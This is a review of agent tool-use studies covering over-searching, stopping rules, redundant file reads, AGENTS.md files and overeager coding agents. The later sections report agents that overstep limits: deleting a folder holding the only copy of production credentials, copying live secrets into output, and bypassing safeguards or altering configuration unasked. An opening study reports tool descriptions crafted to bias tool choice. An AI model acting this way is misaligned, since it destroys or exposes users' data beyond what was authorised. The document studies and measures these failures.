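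A model's choice of tool can depend on equally superficial features. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two identical tools and added a sentence to one tool's description claiming that it was the most effective and "should be called whenever possible". GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used that tool more than seven times as often as the other. When the descriptions were identical, Qwen2.5-7B used the first tool in the list correctly on 76.7% of requests and the second on none. Yang and colleagues' agents were developed from Qwen2.5-7B, so some sensitivity to irrelevant features existed before their training began.

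## Searching on after the evidence is sufficient or the search has failed

After each tool result, an agent either makes another call or answers. The call condition applies here too, and an agent can violate it by continuing to search when it could already answer, by looking for an answer that doesn't exist, or by sending queries to a search engine that has stopped working.

### When the agent could already answer

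In *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, Luo (2026) examined the released version of Search-R1, which Jin and colleagues trained with an outcome-only reward. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, adds retrieved documents to a model's context.) The agent answered 200 questions from HotpotQA, with at most four searches per question. A typical HotpotQA question needs facts from two Wikipedia articles. At the start and after every search, Luo used a separate prompt to get an immediate answer from the question and the documents retrieved so far. The agent never saw these answers, so they could not affect its behavior.

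The agent's immediate answer already matched the reference before 143 of its 523 searches (27%). At most 37 of those 143 were first searches, because the immediate answer was right on only 37 questions before any search. At least 106 came after the agent had already retrieved something.

Search-R1 answered 93 questions correctly, and on 60 of them it could have stopped searching earlier and still been right. On 10 others, it would have been right if it had answered earlier, but it kept searching and got them wrong.

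Luo then calculated the effect of ideal stopping, using a hypothetical oracle that can see the reference answers. On the questions Search-R1 gets right, the oracle stops as soon as the immediate answer is correct, which removes 131 searches without reducing accuracy. Stopping after the same number of searches on every question works much less well. The last column below shows the share of correct answers minus 0.05 per search, the same penalty as in the earlier examples.

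| When the search stops | Searches per question | Correct answers | Score after the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any search | 0 | 18.5% | 18.5 |
| After one search | 1 | 34.0% | 29.0 |
| After two | 2 | 43.0% | 33.0 |
| After three | 3 | 46.0% | 31.0 |
| After four | 4 | 47.0% | 27.0 |
| When Search-R1 chooses | 2.6 | 46.5% | 33.4 |
| When the oracle chooses | 2.0 | 46.5% | 36.7 |

Each further search raises average accuracy, though the gain shrinks from 15.5 points to 1. A reward that ignores the number of searches therefore favors using all four. With a penalty for each search, the best fixed budget is two searches. Search-R1's own choices score about the same as that budget and some way below the oracle.

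The oracle is an unfair standard, though, because it counts a lucky guess as an answer the agent already had, and the agent has no reference to check against. To see how much of the gap a realistic rule could close, Luo trained a small separate model to judge whether the retrieved documents were sufficient and to list what was missing. On 800 new questions, it cut the number of searches from 2,081 to 2,004, or 3.7%, and accuracy fell by 0.6 points. It stopped the agent early on 69 questions, and on 27 of those the immediate answer was still wrong. It also failed to stop the agent early on most of the 294 questions where doing so would have been safe at some point. A simpler judge, trained only to label the evidence sufficient or insufficient, stopped the agent too readily. In a preliminary test, it cut the average number of searches from 2.6 to 1.4, and accuracy fell from 36.5% to 31.5%.

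If even a model trained to judge whether the evidence is sufficient can rarely do so, many of Search-R1's extra searches may come from ordinary uncertainty rather than habit. Luo did not test the model as it was before reinforcement learning, so the results can't show whether training increased the extra searches. The Databricks team did compare versions of its agent, and training reduced the searches it made after it had all the evidence.

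### When there is no answer to find

Some questions have no answer, and the right response is to say so. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) collected 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of these ask about things nobody knows yet, such as the winner of the 2030 World Cup. Others have a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out something essential, such as asking for the capital of Georgia without specifying which Georgia. The answerable half was matched to these questions by length and topic. The researchers tested nine models with and without a search tool, allowed up to ten searches per question, and had another model judge the responses.

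They measure cost with Tokens Per Correctness, or TPC. This is the total cost of all responses divided by the number of correct ones, and abstaining counts as correct when the question is unanswerable. The cost of a response is

cost = generated tokens + 0.25 × input tokens + 500 × number of searches

with weights based on typical commercial prices. A response that generates 400 tokens, reads 2,000 and makes two searches costs 400 + 500 + 1,000 = 1,900. If half of such responses are correct, TPC is 3,800.

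The table gives results for two pairs of related models, each with a chat version and a reasoning version, along with the average for all nine models.

| Model | Answerable questions right, without and with search | Correct abstentions, without and with search | TPC, without and with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (chat) | 57.5%, 71.7% | 53.5%, 47.6% | 176, 828 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 62.5%, 73.2% | 52.3%, 49.2% | 722, 1,020 |
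| Qwen3-235B-Instruct (chat) | 60.7%, 72.1% | 52.8%, 52.5% | 281, 812 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (reasoning) | 62.2%, 72.8% | 53.3%, 51.2% | 1,118, 1,292 |
| Average of nine models | 55.5%, 68.8% | 53.6%, 47.7% | 382, 765 |

Search helps on answerable questions and hurts on unanswerable ones, but the harm varies by model. Xie and colleagues report an average drop of 7 points in correct abstentions, though their figures for the nine models average 5.9. More than half of that drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average.

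They also conclude that reasoning models over-search more than chat models. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because TPC counts every generated token, and reasoning models write long chains of thought whether or not they search. In both pairs above, adding the search tool raised TPC by less in the reasoning version than in the chat version. In a separate analysis, the researchers removed searches from the end of each model's correct responses to find the fewest that still gave a correct response. GPT-4o-mini made 0.83 searches per question when it needed 0.47, and o4-mini, the reasoning model, made 0.41 when it needed 0.25. By this measure, the reasoning model over-searched slightly less, making 64% more searches than it needed, compared with 75% for the chat model.

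Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled its TPC, while its correct abstentions fell by only 1.2 points. The highest TPC was 38,900, about 221 times that of GPT-4o-mini without search. It came from o4-mini-deep-research, an OpenAI product that searches at length before it writes a report. That system had the best accuracy on answerable questions and the worst record on unanswerable ones. OpenAI has not published enough detail about how it trained these models to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from other differences between them.

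Varying only the limit on searches gives a cleaner result. o4-mini responded correctly to 57.4% of all questions with no searches allowed and 60.9% with up to three. Raising the limit from three to nineteen roughly doubled TPC, but the share of correct responses was 60.1%. TPC in this test is several times higher than in the table, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. The model kept searching long after the average gain had disappeared, which violates the call condition at any price above zero.

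Poor search results also raised TPC. When Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with a collection of general web pages, the average across six models rose 3.6-fold, while accuracy hardly changed. They attribute the rise to extra searches, although longer retrieved documents would also raise TPC.

Whether the models abstained depended heavily on what their searches returned. When every document retrieved for an unanswerable question indicated that the question had no answer, the models abstained 89% to 99% of the time. When every document appeared to support some answer, they abstained 16% to 20% of the time. Only 13% to 22% of the retrieved documents indicated that the question had no answer, presumably because people seldom write about what nobody knows. A model searching on an unanswerable question will therefore mostly find text that seems to bring it closer to an answer.

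Over-searching can also build up over a conversation. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to eight earlier questions before the one they scored. If the earlier questions were all answerable, the model abstained less often on the final one, and if they were all unanswerable, its abstention stayed steady or improved slightly. TPC rose with conversation length in every case, partly because longer conversations have more input tokens. The model's weights didn't change, so its greater tendency to attempt an answer after answerable questions came from the earlier turns.

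When the prompt told six of the models that abstaining was a valid response, average correct abstentions rose from 50.2% to 60.2% and TPC fell by about a quarter, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points. Such a simple instruction would probably not have changed a rigid habit. The models may have treated the search tool as a sign that the user expected an answer.

### When the search engine is broken

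Zhang and colleagues directly recorded whether agents noticed that their searches were failing, which tests with unanswerable questions don't show. For each HotpotQA question, they gave the agent a knowledge base of ten paragraphs, two of which contained the necessary facts. The agent had eight actions, and could use each one to search, look up a keyword in the current article, or finish with an answer. To break the search, the researchers replaced its results with paragraphs from other questions' knowledge bases.

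The search did not always stay broken. In some runs it recovered after one, two or three results, in others it failed from the third result onwards, and in others it never failed. Always giving up and never giving up would therefore both be poor policies. The reported success rate is an average over six such conditions.

To record the agent's judgement separately from its actions, they copied the conversation before each action and asked the copy to say in one word whether the latest result was useful. They then discarded the copy, so the question never entered the agent's own context. When the four open models also commented on the results in their ordinary reasoning, their comments agreed with the one-word answers 87% to 96% of the time.

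Every model whose judgements were recorded called a broken engine's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most of them could also recognise useful results, calling a paragraph with the needed facts useful at least 77% of the time when they first retrieved it, though Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time. Yet models rarely answered even after judging five results in a row useless. Qwen3-8B did so on 1 of 292 questions, Llama-3.1-8B on 1 of 282, Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1 of 284.

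Claude Haiku 4.5 had run out of actions on nearly all of those 284 questions, but it got 114 right when the software forced it to answer after five useless results. The smaller models were right 15% to 17% of the time if they answered at that point, and at most 7% of the time if they continued as they chose.

#### Comparing agents at the same step

An agent that answers after many useless results may be responding to them, or it may answer late whatever it has seen. Zhang and colleagues' first measure did not distinguish these cases. It compared the chance of answering after four or five failures with the chance after one or two, and a simulated agent that ignored the results and always answered at its sixth action scored +0.5.

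Their better measure, Δ (delta), compares histories of the same length. Suppose two rollouts have each reached five results. In one, the agent judged all five useless. In the other, it judged the second useful and the last three useless. Δ is the chance of answering in the first kind of history minus the chance in the second. An agent that stops based only on the step count or a deadline is equally likely to answer in both, so its Δ is zero. An agent that stops because useless results have piled up is more likely to answer in the first, so its Δ is positive. In simulations, agents that stopped at a fixed step or deadline scored zero, and one that stopped after five useless judgements in a row scored +0.38.

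The four open models scored between −0.11 and −0.02 with the basic prompt. A negative value does not necessarily show that an agent ignored the failures, because an agent that found something useful earlier has a good reason to answer. The researchers used a regression to separate the effect of the failures from the effect of earlier useful findings. In the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each additional judgement of "useless" lowered the chance of answering by only 1 to 2 percentage points. The pattern held on 300 new questions and in a fact-checking task.

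These agents rated the last result, not the chance that the next search would fail, so the researchers also asked each of the three smaller models to estimate its chance of success if it continued and if it answered immediately. Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing, which fits the misjudgement explanation. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B often rated answering as the better option but searched anyway. Llama answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering. The behaviour of these two models is better described as a failure to act on their judgement.

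#### Permission, deadlines and prices

Zhang and colleagues then added instructions to the prompt to see whether the agents lacked some piece of information. In the table, success is the average for the four open models over the six conditions, calculated from their separate scores.

| What the researchers added | Success | Δ, lowest and highest of the four models | Effect on stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
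| Nothing | 35.3% | −0.11, −0.02 | Most agents use up their actions on a broken engine |
| Permission to answer from memory | 35.6% | −0.32, +0.01 | Qwen3-8B answers earlier, even when the engine would have recovered |
| Permission and a stated budget | 42.1% | −0.20, 0.00 | The three smaller models mostly answer on their last action |
| Permission, budget and a price of 0.05 per call | 41.9% | −0.19, +0.09 | Much the same, but Qwen3-32B's stops partly follow the evidence |
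| A stopping rule in words | 36.0% | −0.31, +0.09 | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B follow it in part |
| The same rule enforced by software | 40.3% | +0.33, +0.37 | Agents answer after five useless results in a row |

The budget instruction told agents that they had eight actions and that an unanswered question counted as wrong. The smaller models searched until they had just enough budget left to answer, which makes sense if extra calls carry no penalty. When the researchers doubled the budget to sixteen actions, the typical answer came at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth, and calls to a broken search engine roughly doubled with no gain in success. Agents that searched out of habit, regardless of consequences, would not have adjusted so closely to the deadline.

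The stated penalty for searching is a harder test of whether an agent weighs the drawbacks of another search. An agent that has seen five useless results and waits until its eighth action to answer makes two more searches, for a penalty of 0.10. Its chance of being right from memory is about 0.15, so waiting makes sense only if those searches would raise that chance by more than 0.10. In this experiment, they never would once the engine had failed five times in a row. The smaller models could not know that for certain, but they waited for the deadline as before, and the penalty made no visible difference.

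Claude Haiku 4.5 responded much more strongly. With permission, a budget and a price in the prompt, it answered 98.5% of questions when the search engine was broken, and its overall success rose from 51.8% to 66.3%. At a given step, however, it was no more likely to stop when the results were useless, so it had become more willing to answer but no better at judging when to do so. This model was not run with the budget alone, so the price may not have contributed to the change.

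Under the enforced rule, the software removed the search and lookup actions after five judgements of "useless" in a row, leaving only the option to answer. This raised success by 2.6 to 9.7 points for all four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. The rule's positive Δ follows from its design, so it is not evidence about the agents. The gain in success shows that the agents would have done better if they had acted on their judgements.

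The rule has two weaknesses. Asking for a judgement after every result adds three to five short model calls per question, though software that reads the judgement from the agent's ordinary reasoning avoids most of them. The threshold of five suits engines that recover within three failures, but when the engine recovered only after five, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success from 41.0% to 19.7% because the agent stopped searching just before the results improved.

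In another test, the researchers added a working backup search and described it as slower and more expensive. When the main engine was broken, Qwen3-32B switched to the backup by the fourth action on 95% of questions, and Qwen3-8B on 73%. Both models had almost never stopped searching when the only alternative was to answer. This suggests that they persisted more because they avoid answering without evidence than because they stick with a failing tool. Llama-3.1-8B switched on only 17%, and its success rate on those questions was 5%, compared with 50% when the main engine worked.

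#### How this differs from the rat experiment

An agent that calls results useless and keeps requesting them is more like a rat pressing a lever that no longer delivers food than a rat that keeps pressing in an outcome-devaluation test, where the food has lost its value. A correct answer was worth as much to the agents as before, but searching had stopped leading to one. The agents also saw a fresh result after every search, whereas the rats in the devaluation test got no pellets. Pressing a lever a few more times after the food stops is reasonable, because the food may come back.

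The rat experiment also depends on comparing short training with long training, and Zhang and colleagues trained no models. Their nearest substitute is Search-R1, which they ran with its own prompt. On a broken engine, it answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched to the end of its budget on 45%. On most of the rest, it answered somewhere in between. At a given step, it was no more likely to answer after a longer run of failures. (This comparison uses the point at which the engine broke, because Search-R1 also called 89% of genuine results useless, which makes its judgements a poor guide.)

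Zhang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B, the model from which Search-R1 was trained. On the same broken engine, Qwen2.5-7B answered 52% of questions, typically at its second action, and Search-R1 answered 53%, typically at its third. Across all conditions, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 19.2% of the time and Search-R1 40.3%. The comparison is rough because the prompts also differed, but it gives no sign that reinforcement learning made the agent more persistent with a broken tool. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, both general chat models, were far more persistent than either and answered only 4 and 8 of 300 questions. Their developers may also have used reinforcement learning, but evidently a model doesn't need Search-R1's training on search questions to keep querying a broken engine.

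### Stopping too soon

Search-R1 stopped too soon on the 27% of questions that it answered after one or two failed searches, since the engine might have recovered. Reasoning can encourage models to stop early. With a broken engine, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with its reasoning mode on, compared with 11% with it off. When the engine recovered after two failures, the model had already answered 47% of questions without seeing a genuine result.

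*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents that write software documentation, suggests that stopping too early is a more common problem than searching too long. Of the 1,267 documentation changes audited, 33.1% came from agents that had missed the decisive evidence and filled the gap with a plausible assumption. The number of tool calls barely correlated with task difficulty (0.03), which is consistent with a context-free habit but also with many other causes. The paper includes no experiment on training, but it cites an earlier benchmark, SeekBench, as finding that search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of trajectories.

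*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces SeekBench, whose main comparison produced different results. The researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B and four search agents trained by reinforcement learning, including Search-R1, on seven question sets. They discarded questions that agents could answer without searching. A language model labelled the evidence at each step as good if it was clear and sufficient.

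| Model | Answered without ever having good evidence | Had good evidence but gave no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with examples in the prompt | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| Agents trained by reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 8.5% |

The trained agents still answered too soon about a third of the time, but the untrained model did so nearly twice as often. Both columns change as one would expect if training made agents gather more information before answering. SeekBench is therefore poor evidence that reinforcement learning causes early stopping, and it mildly supports the opposite view.

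The improvement may be smaller than it looks. An agent that runs out of steps without answering can't count as having answered too soon, and the trained agents answered less often whatever the quality of their evidence. They were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time when they answered with none, so waiting for evidence was worthwhile. However, Shao and colleagues found that repeating a search barely helped, while refining a query or following up on a result led to better evidence fastest.

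An agent can also stop at about the right time for the wrong reason. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small Qwen model to follow a simulated medical consultation and decide, after each question and answer, whether another model had enough information for a diagnosis. Before training, the model rarely chose to stop, however much the patient had revealed. *CaRT* first fine-tuned it on examples labelled "stop" or "continue". In the three consultations plotted, the fine-tuned model became more likely to stop as the conversation grew longer, whatever the content. Δ would expose this clock-driven stopping, which came from imitating examples, without any reinforcement learning.

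The researchers largely removed it by training on pairs of consultations that differed only in the last question and answer. In each pair, one patient reply made a correct diagnosis much more likely, so the right decision was to stop, while the other didn't help, so the right decision was to continue. Consultation length therefore no longer predicted the label, and the model's stopping rate jumped when the decisive information arrived.

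One version then received further training with GRPO. The reward was +1 for stopping when the diagnosis would be right at least half the time, or for continuing when it would not, and −1 otherwise. This training tended to lengthen the consultations. In a parallel test on mathematics problems, it slightly lengthened the reasoning without improving accuracy. The reward penalised stopping late as heavily as stopping early, so the lack of a penalty for extra calls cannot explain why the model gathered more information.

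## Reading files and data the task does not need

Coding agents gather information mainly by opening files. Each directory listing, keyword search or file read is a tool call. People who say that such an agent looks at too much may mean several things.

Suppose a user gives an agent a whole project and asks it to fix how a program prints dates. The agent might read twelve files when only two matter, reopen one of those two although it hasn't changed, and open a file of production passwords in the same folder. The extra files and the repeated read use tokens and time, so the call condition applies to them. Reading the passwords raises a question of permission instead, because the user might never have intended it, even if it would make a correct fix more likely.

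### How much of the work is reading

*SWE-Pruner* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how a coding agent uses its tokens. The study ran Mini-SWE-Agent, a minimal agent that works through shell commands, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues to fix in open-source Python projects. Commands that searched or displayed files and directories took 76.1% of the tokens, running programs took 12.1%, and editing took 11.8%.

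That figure includes useful reading, since a person who fixes a bug in an unfamiliar program also reads far more than they write. To find out how much of the text the agent could do without, Wang, Shi and colleagues had it attach a question, such as how the program handles authentication, to its file commands. A small model then removed the lines that seemed irrelevant to the question. Token use fell by 23.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 38.3% with GLM-4.6, and the agents solved slightly more issues (360 instead of 353 with Claude, and 283 instead of 277 with GLM). They also took 18% to 26% fewer steps, so part of the saving came from issuing fewer commands.

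*ContextBench* (2026) evaluated how well four leading models and five coding agents retrieve relevant code. The models favoured recall over precision, accepting irrelevant code rather than missing something relevant, and they left much of the code they retrieved unused. Models that balanced how often and how much they retrieved solved more tasks at lower cost, while aggressive retrieval mainly added tokens. This compares different models, though, and a stronger model may simply need to look at less code.

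In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, Sam-Bodden (2026) tested how little code a model needs to fix an issue. He used the 70 issues in SWE-bench Verified whose accepted fix changes at least two files and whose test set-up worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the files that the accepted fix changes, in one of three forms, and had to write its own fix.

| Code the model received | Average tokens | Issues solved, out of 70 | Tokens per solved issue |
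|---|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 25,426 | 19 | 93,700 |
| The parts the fix changes, with outlines of the rest | 8,629 | 23 | 26,300 |
| The parts the fix changes, with most of the rest removed | 6,876 | 25 | 19,300 |

The shortened versions did at least as well as whole files and used 3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. The differences in issues solved mean little, because when Sam-Bodden reran the last version with identical settings, it solved 23 issues instead of 25, and six issues changed outcome.

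This test measures what the model needed in hindsight. Sam-Bodden chose the code by looking at the accepted fix, which a working agent doesn't have, and the shortened versions also showed where to make the change. The model had to answer in one go, without running the program or opening anything else, so the result is weak evidence about an agent that has to find the bug itself.

### Why much of the exploring is justified

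An agent in an unfamiliar codebase has to decide which files to open before it knows what they contain. Suppose that a bug is equally likely to be in any of ten files, that finding it raises the chance of a correct fix by 0.60, and that each read carries a penalty of 0.05, where a correct fix is worth 1. The first read has a one-in-ten chance of finding the bug, so its expected benefit is 0.06, which exceeds the penalty. Each failed read makes the next more promising, because fewer files remain. On average, the agent opens 5.5 files before it finds the bug, and 4.5 of them are irrelevant. Someone reviewing the log would therefore see more than 80% of the reads as useless, although each was worth making given what the agent knew at the time.

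With twenty files, the first read on its own has an expected gain of only 0.03, less than its penalty of 0.05. The full search is still worthwhile, because it takes 10.5 reads on average, for a total penalty of 0.525 and a gain of 0.60. With more than 23 files, the penalty for opening them one by one exceeds the gain, and the agent should first narrow the choice with a method that has a smaller penalty, such as a keyword search. Even an ideal agent would retrieve more code than it used, so the size of the gap that *ContextBench* found between retrieved and used code can't by itself show how much of the reading was excess.

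An agent also cannot replace most of this reading with summaries. In a second test, Sam-Bodden gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a set of 45 questions about how 15 pieces of code behave. It answered 27 correctly from the source code and 4 from a short summary, and the result was the same whether a small model or a leading one had written the summary. It is therefore sensible for an agent to open the code instead of trusting a description of it.

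The argument for exploring weakens once the agent has found the right place. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Majgaonkar and colleagues, who found that failed attempts at coding tasks were consistently longer than successful ones. In 72% to 81% of the failed attempts, the agent had already identified the file that needed changing. The extra work may have been an attempt to understand a difficult bug, or it may have been repetition. One useful test would be to tell an agent where the bug is and count how many other files it opens before making the change. An agent that reads out of habit should open about as many files as it does when it isn't told.

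How much an agent reads also depends on what it has already seen, at least in GLM-4.6. When Wang, Shi and colleagues filtered its reads on a task of answering questions about a codebase, it took 29% to 41% more steps and opened more files before answering, apparently to make up for the missing text. It still used fewer tokens in total.

### Reading the same file again

A repeated read is easier to judge, because the agent already has the information. Wang, Xu and colleagues counted how often an agent requested lines it had already received from a file that had not changed since. They then built Ledger, a software layer around the agent that records what the agent has read, changed and tried.

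Before each step, Ledger adds a short note to the prompt that lists the files the agent has read and whether they have changed since. It also checks each command the agent proposes against its record. If the agent asks for text that is still current and still visible in its context, Ledger points to the earlier result instead of running the command. If the agent asks again, Ledger allows the read. Repeated test runs go ahead with a warning, since the agent may have a reason for them.

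The table covers all 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. A turn is one model response, usually containing one command.

| Agent and model | Repeated reads, without and with Ledger | Turns, without and with Ledger | Issues solved, without and with Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5 mini | 1,875, 1,421 | 10,171, 8,986 | 56.2%, 64.2% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, MiniMax M2.5 | 5,840, 3,790 | 30,219, 20,566 | 75.8%, 81.0% |
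| Codex, MiniMax M2.5 | 5,097, 4,784 | 25,271, 20,736 | 74.8%, 78.2% |

Without Ledger, all three agents made about one repeated read for every five turns. Ledger cut the total by 24.2%, 35.1% and 6.1%, but much of that came from shorter runs, and the agents seem to have kept asking for text they already had at nearly the same rate. As a share of turns, repeated reads fell only from 18% to 16% for GPT-5 mini and from 19% to 18% for MiniMax in Mini-SWE-Agent, and rose from 20% to 23% in Codex. Wang, Xu and colleagues counted requests, so these totals may include some that the software refused.

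That persistence looks a little like habit, but the agent may instead lose track of what it has read in a context of many thousands of tokens. It may also find recent text easier to use than the same text far back, in which case a second read does some good. The researchers tested the two parts of Ledger separately, and the results favour the idea that agents lose track. With MiniMax in Mini-SWE-Agent, the note alone, with no blocking, cut turns from about 30,200 to 21,300. An agent that reread files purely out of habit would have had no reason to respond to a list of what it had read.

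Blocking alone hardly changed MiniMax's number of turns, but it raised the share of issues solved to 80.4%, which was most of the full gain. So either the repeated commands did some harm beyond the resources they used, or the warnings about repeated tests helped. Wang, Xu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and Sam-Bodden's repeat shows that results vary between runs. The gain for GPT-5 mini is still too large to be noise, because Ledger solved 59 issues that the plain agent missed and failed on only 19 that the plain agent solved.

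### Instruction files and old comments

Some unnecessary reading comes from text that developers leave in the project. Many write a file called AGENTS.md, or CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's agent, that describes the project and how to work on it. The coding agent receives this file with every task.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help by running the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 300 tasks from SWE-bench and 138 new tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written such a file. Model-written files lowered the share of tasks solved by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, neither a significant change, and raised the cost by 20% and 23%. The developers' own files raised the share of tasks solved by 2.4%, also not significant, and the cost by up to 19%.

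The agents cost more to run with an instruction file because they searched more, opened and wrote more files, and ran more tests. They followed the instructions closely. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. But project overviews, which should reduce exploration, did not help the agents find the relevant files sooner. GPT-5.1 mini searched for the instruction file and read it several times, although the text was already in its context.

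Apart from that last behaviour, the agents gathered more information because someone had told them to be thorough. A developer can undo this by deleting the instruction, whereas a habit in the model's weights would remain. The amount of work agents did without any file also varied greatly. On the same SWE-bench tasks, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 took an average of 54.4 steps and Codex with GPT-5.2 took 12.5, though a step may cover different amounts of work in the two products.

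Comments in the code can also distract agents from their task. Programmers often leave TODO comments that refer to a numbered bug report, and they tend to forget them after someone has fixed the bug. In *Agent Distraction*, Saccone and Garikapati (2026) of Google analysed records of coding agents used by thousands of the company's engineers. Agents came across at least one such comment in 13% of the sessions in which they read files. They ignored it 94% of the time and acted on the bug in the other 6%. In 83% of the sessions where they acted, the developer had not asked them to.

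Of these unrequested detours, 41% concerned bugs that were already closed and 57% concerned open bugs. In 61% of the detours into open bugs, the agent only looked the bug up, which was needless reading, and in the other 39% it also edited code.

Sessions with a detour took 70% more steps and 77% more tokens, after Saccone and Garikapati adjusted for factors such as the developer, the type of task and the number of files read. The adjustment can't rule out that agents take more detours in sessions that were going badly anyway. The total effect is also small, because only about one file-reading session in 150 includes an unrequested detour, if each exposed session contains one such comment.

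Searches set off by a code comment resemble the tool calls that Yang and colleagues tied to planted tags, except that the comment has some bearing on the code and the agents nearly always ignored it. Google responded by having other agents find and remove thousands of obsolete comments, which removes the triggers but doesn't change the agents' tendency to act on them.

Reinforcement learning could plausibly have contributed to all of this, since a reward for passing tests doesn't penalise extra reads. Gloaguen and colleagues note that companies now train their models to use the tools in their own coding agents. But the companies behind the commercial models tested here have not disclosed the rewards they used or released versions from before this training. The findings are consistent with a trained habit of extra reading but do not establish one, because reasonable exploration, poor memory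 for earlier reads and obedience to instructions account for much of the same behaviour.

### Data and access the user did not intend

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, study harmless requests that an agent can complete without overstepping. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains rubbish, project files and an old file with the only copy of the production credentials. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything, whereas a careful agent would have deleted only the rubbish and asked about the rest.

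This benchmark counts an action as overeager if the request didn't authorise it and it either changes something or reads a location the researchers marked as sensitive, such as the folder of login keys or the shell command history. Opening an ordinary file unrelated to the task never counts, so the benchmark's rates don't measure how often agents read files they don't need.

Most of the violations the benchmark counted were changes rather than reads. In one full repeat, Claude Code overstepped in 12.4% of runs. Judging by the rates for each kind of scenario, about half of those cases came from scenarios about bypassing safeguards, skipping file locks and altering configuration. About an eighth came from scenarios about collecting credentials, which include the clearest examples of forbidden reads, though some of those scenarios involve writing a password to a file. The rules that flag these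 actions also tend to flag too many. In a sample of 50 runs, they flagged 25, and human reviewers agreed with 19 of those flags.

#### Stating the scope

The researchers first compared two versions of 76 scenarios that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to touch. All runs used Claude Code, with three models.

| Model in Claude Code | Overeager runs with the scope stated | Overeager runs without it |
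|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The rise from 0.0% to 17.1% is 13 runs out of 76, and it occurred with GLM-4.6, not an Anthropic model. Qu, Zhang and colleagues treat the statement in the prompt as a measurement flaw, because it lets an agent match actions against a list instead of working out what the user would want. The result is mostly good news for users, since the agents respected limits when the prompt stated them.

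The effect may be much smaller in general. In the main set of 500 scenarios, which also vary the wording, files and traps, the rate for GLM-4.6 was 14.4% with no stated limits and 2.6 points lower with explicit ones, a difference that could be chance. Results on the smaller set were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the MiniMax runs without the statement, the rate was 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

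#### The software around the model

Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of the main runs inside Claude Code, 10.4% inside Google's Gemini CLI, 5.4% inside Codex and 1.1% inside OpenHands, an open-source agent that in this set-up asked before it continued. Because the weights were the same each time, a tendency learned in training may be present in all four, but the surrounding software largely determines whether the model acts on it.

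*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher overall rate, with 19.51% of 10,000 runs overeager. The researchers ran four agent products with five models each, 500 times per pair. The rate ranged from 4.8% to 57.2% across pairs, and the choice of agent product explained 56% of this variation, compared with 21% for the choice of model.

They describe 19.51% as the rate in tests designed to elicit the behavior, not the rate in everyday use. Their program chose scenarios partly by how often those scenarios had already made the same agent misbehave. It also added pressure, such as a claim that a demonstration was five minutes away, or a sentence inviting the agent to clean up "anything else". Besides runs that triggered a trap, it counted any run that ended with a file added or removed, even if the user would have been happy with the change.

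That last rule, under which an agent that leaves a working file behind counts as overeager, probably explains why OpenHands went from the best result to the worst. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, its rate was 1.1% in the earlier benchmark and 42.8% here. The two studies also differ in other ways, so the size of the jump is hard to interpret, but the ranking of agents depends on what counts as overeager.

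In one *SNARE* example, a user asks an agent for a database migration and tells it to reuse existing configuration. The folder holds a file with live production credentials. All four agents opened the file and copied the credentials into their output, when they could have referred to them by variable name. The trap fires only when the secret appears in the new file, so it would not fire for an agent that read the credentials without copying them. It is also debatable whether the read was out of bounds, since the user had asked for the existing configuration.

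### Choosing a more powerful tool than necessary

An agent can also gain access it doesn't need through its choice of tool. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about a user's calendar. The agent could answer it with a tool that reads the calendar or with one that opens the whole workspace, including emails and files, but the second tool exposes far more if something goes wrong.

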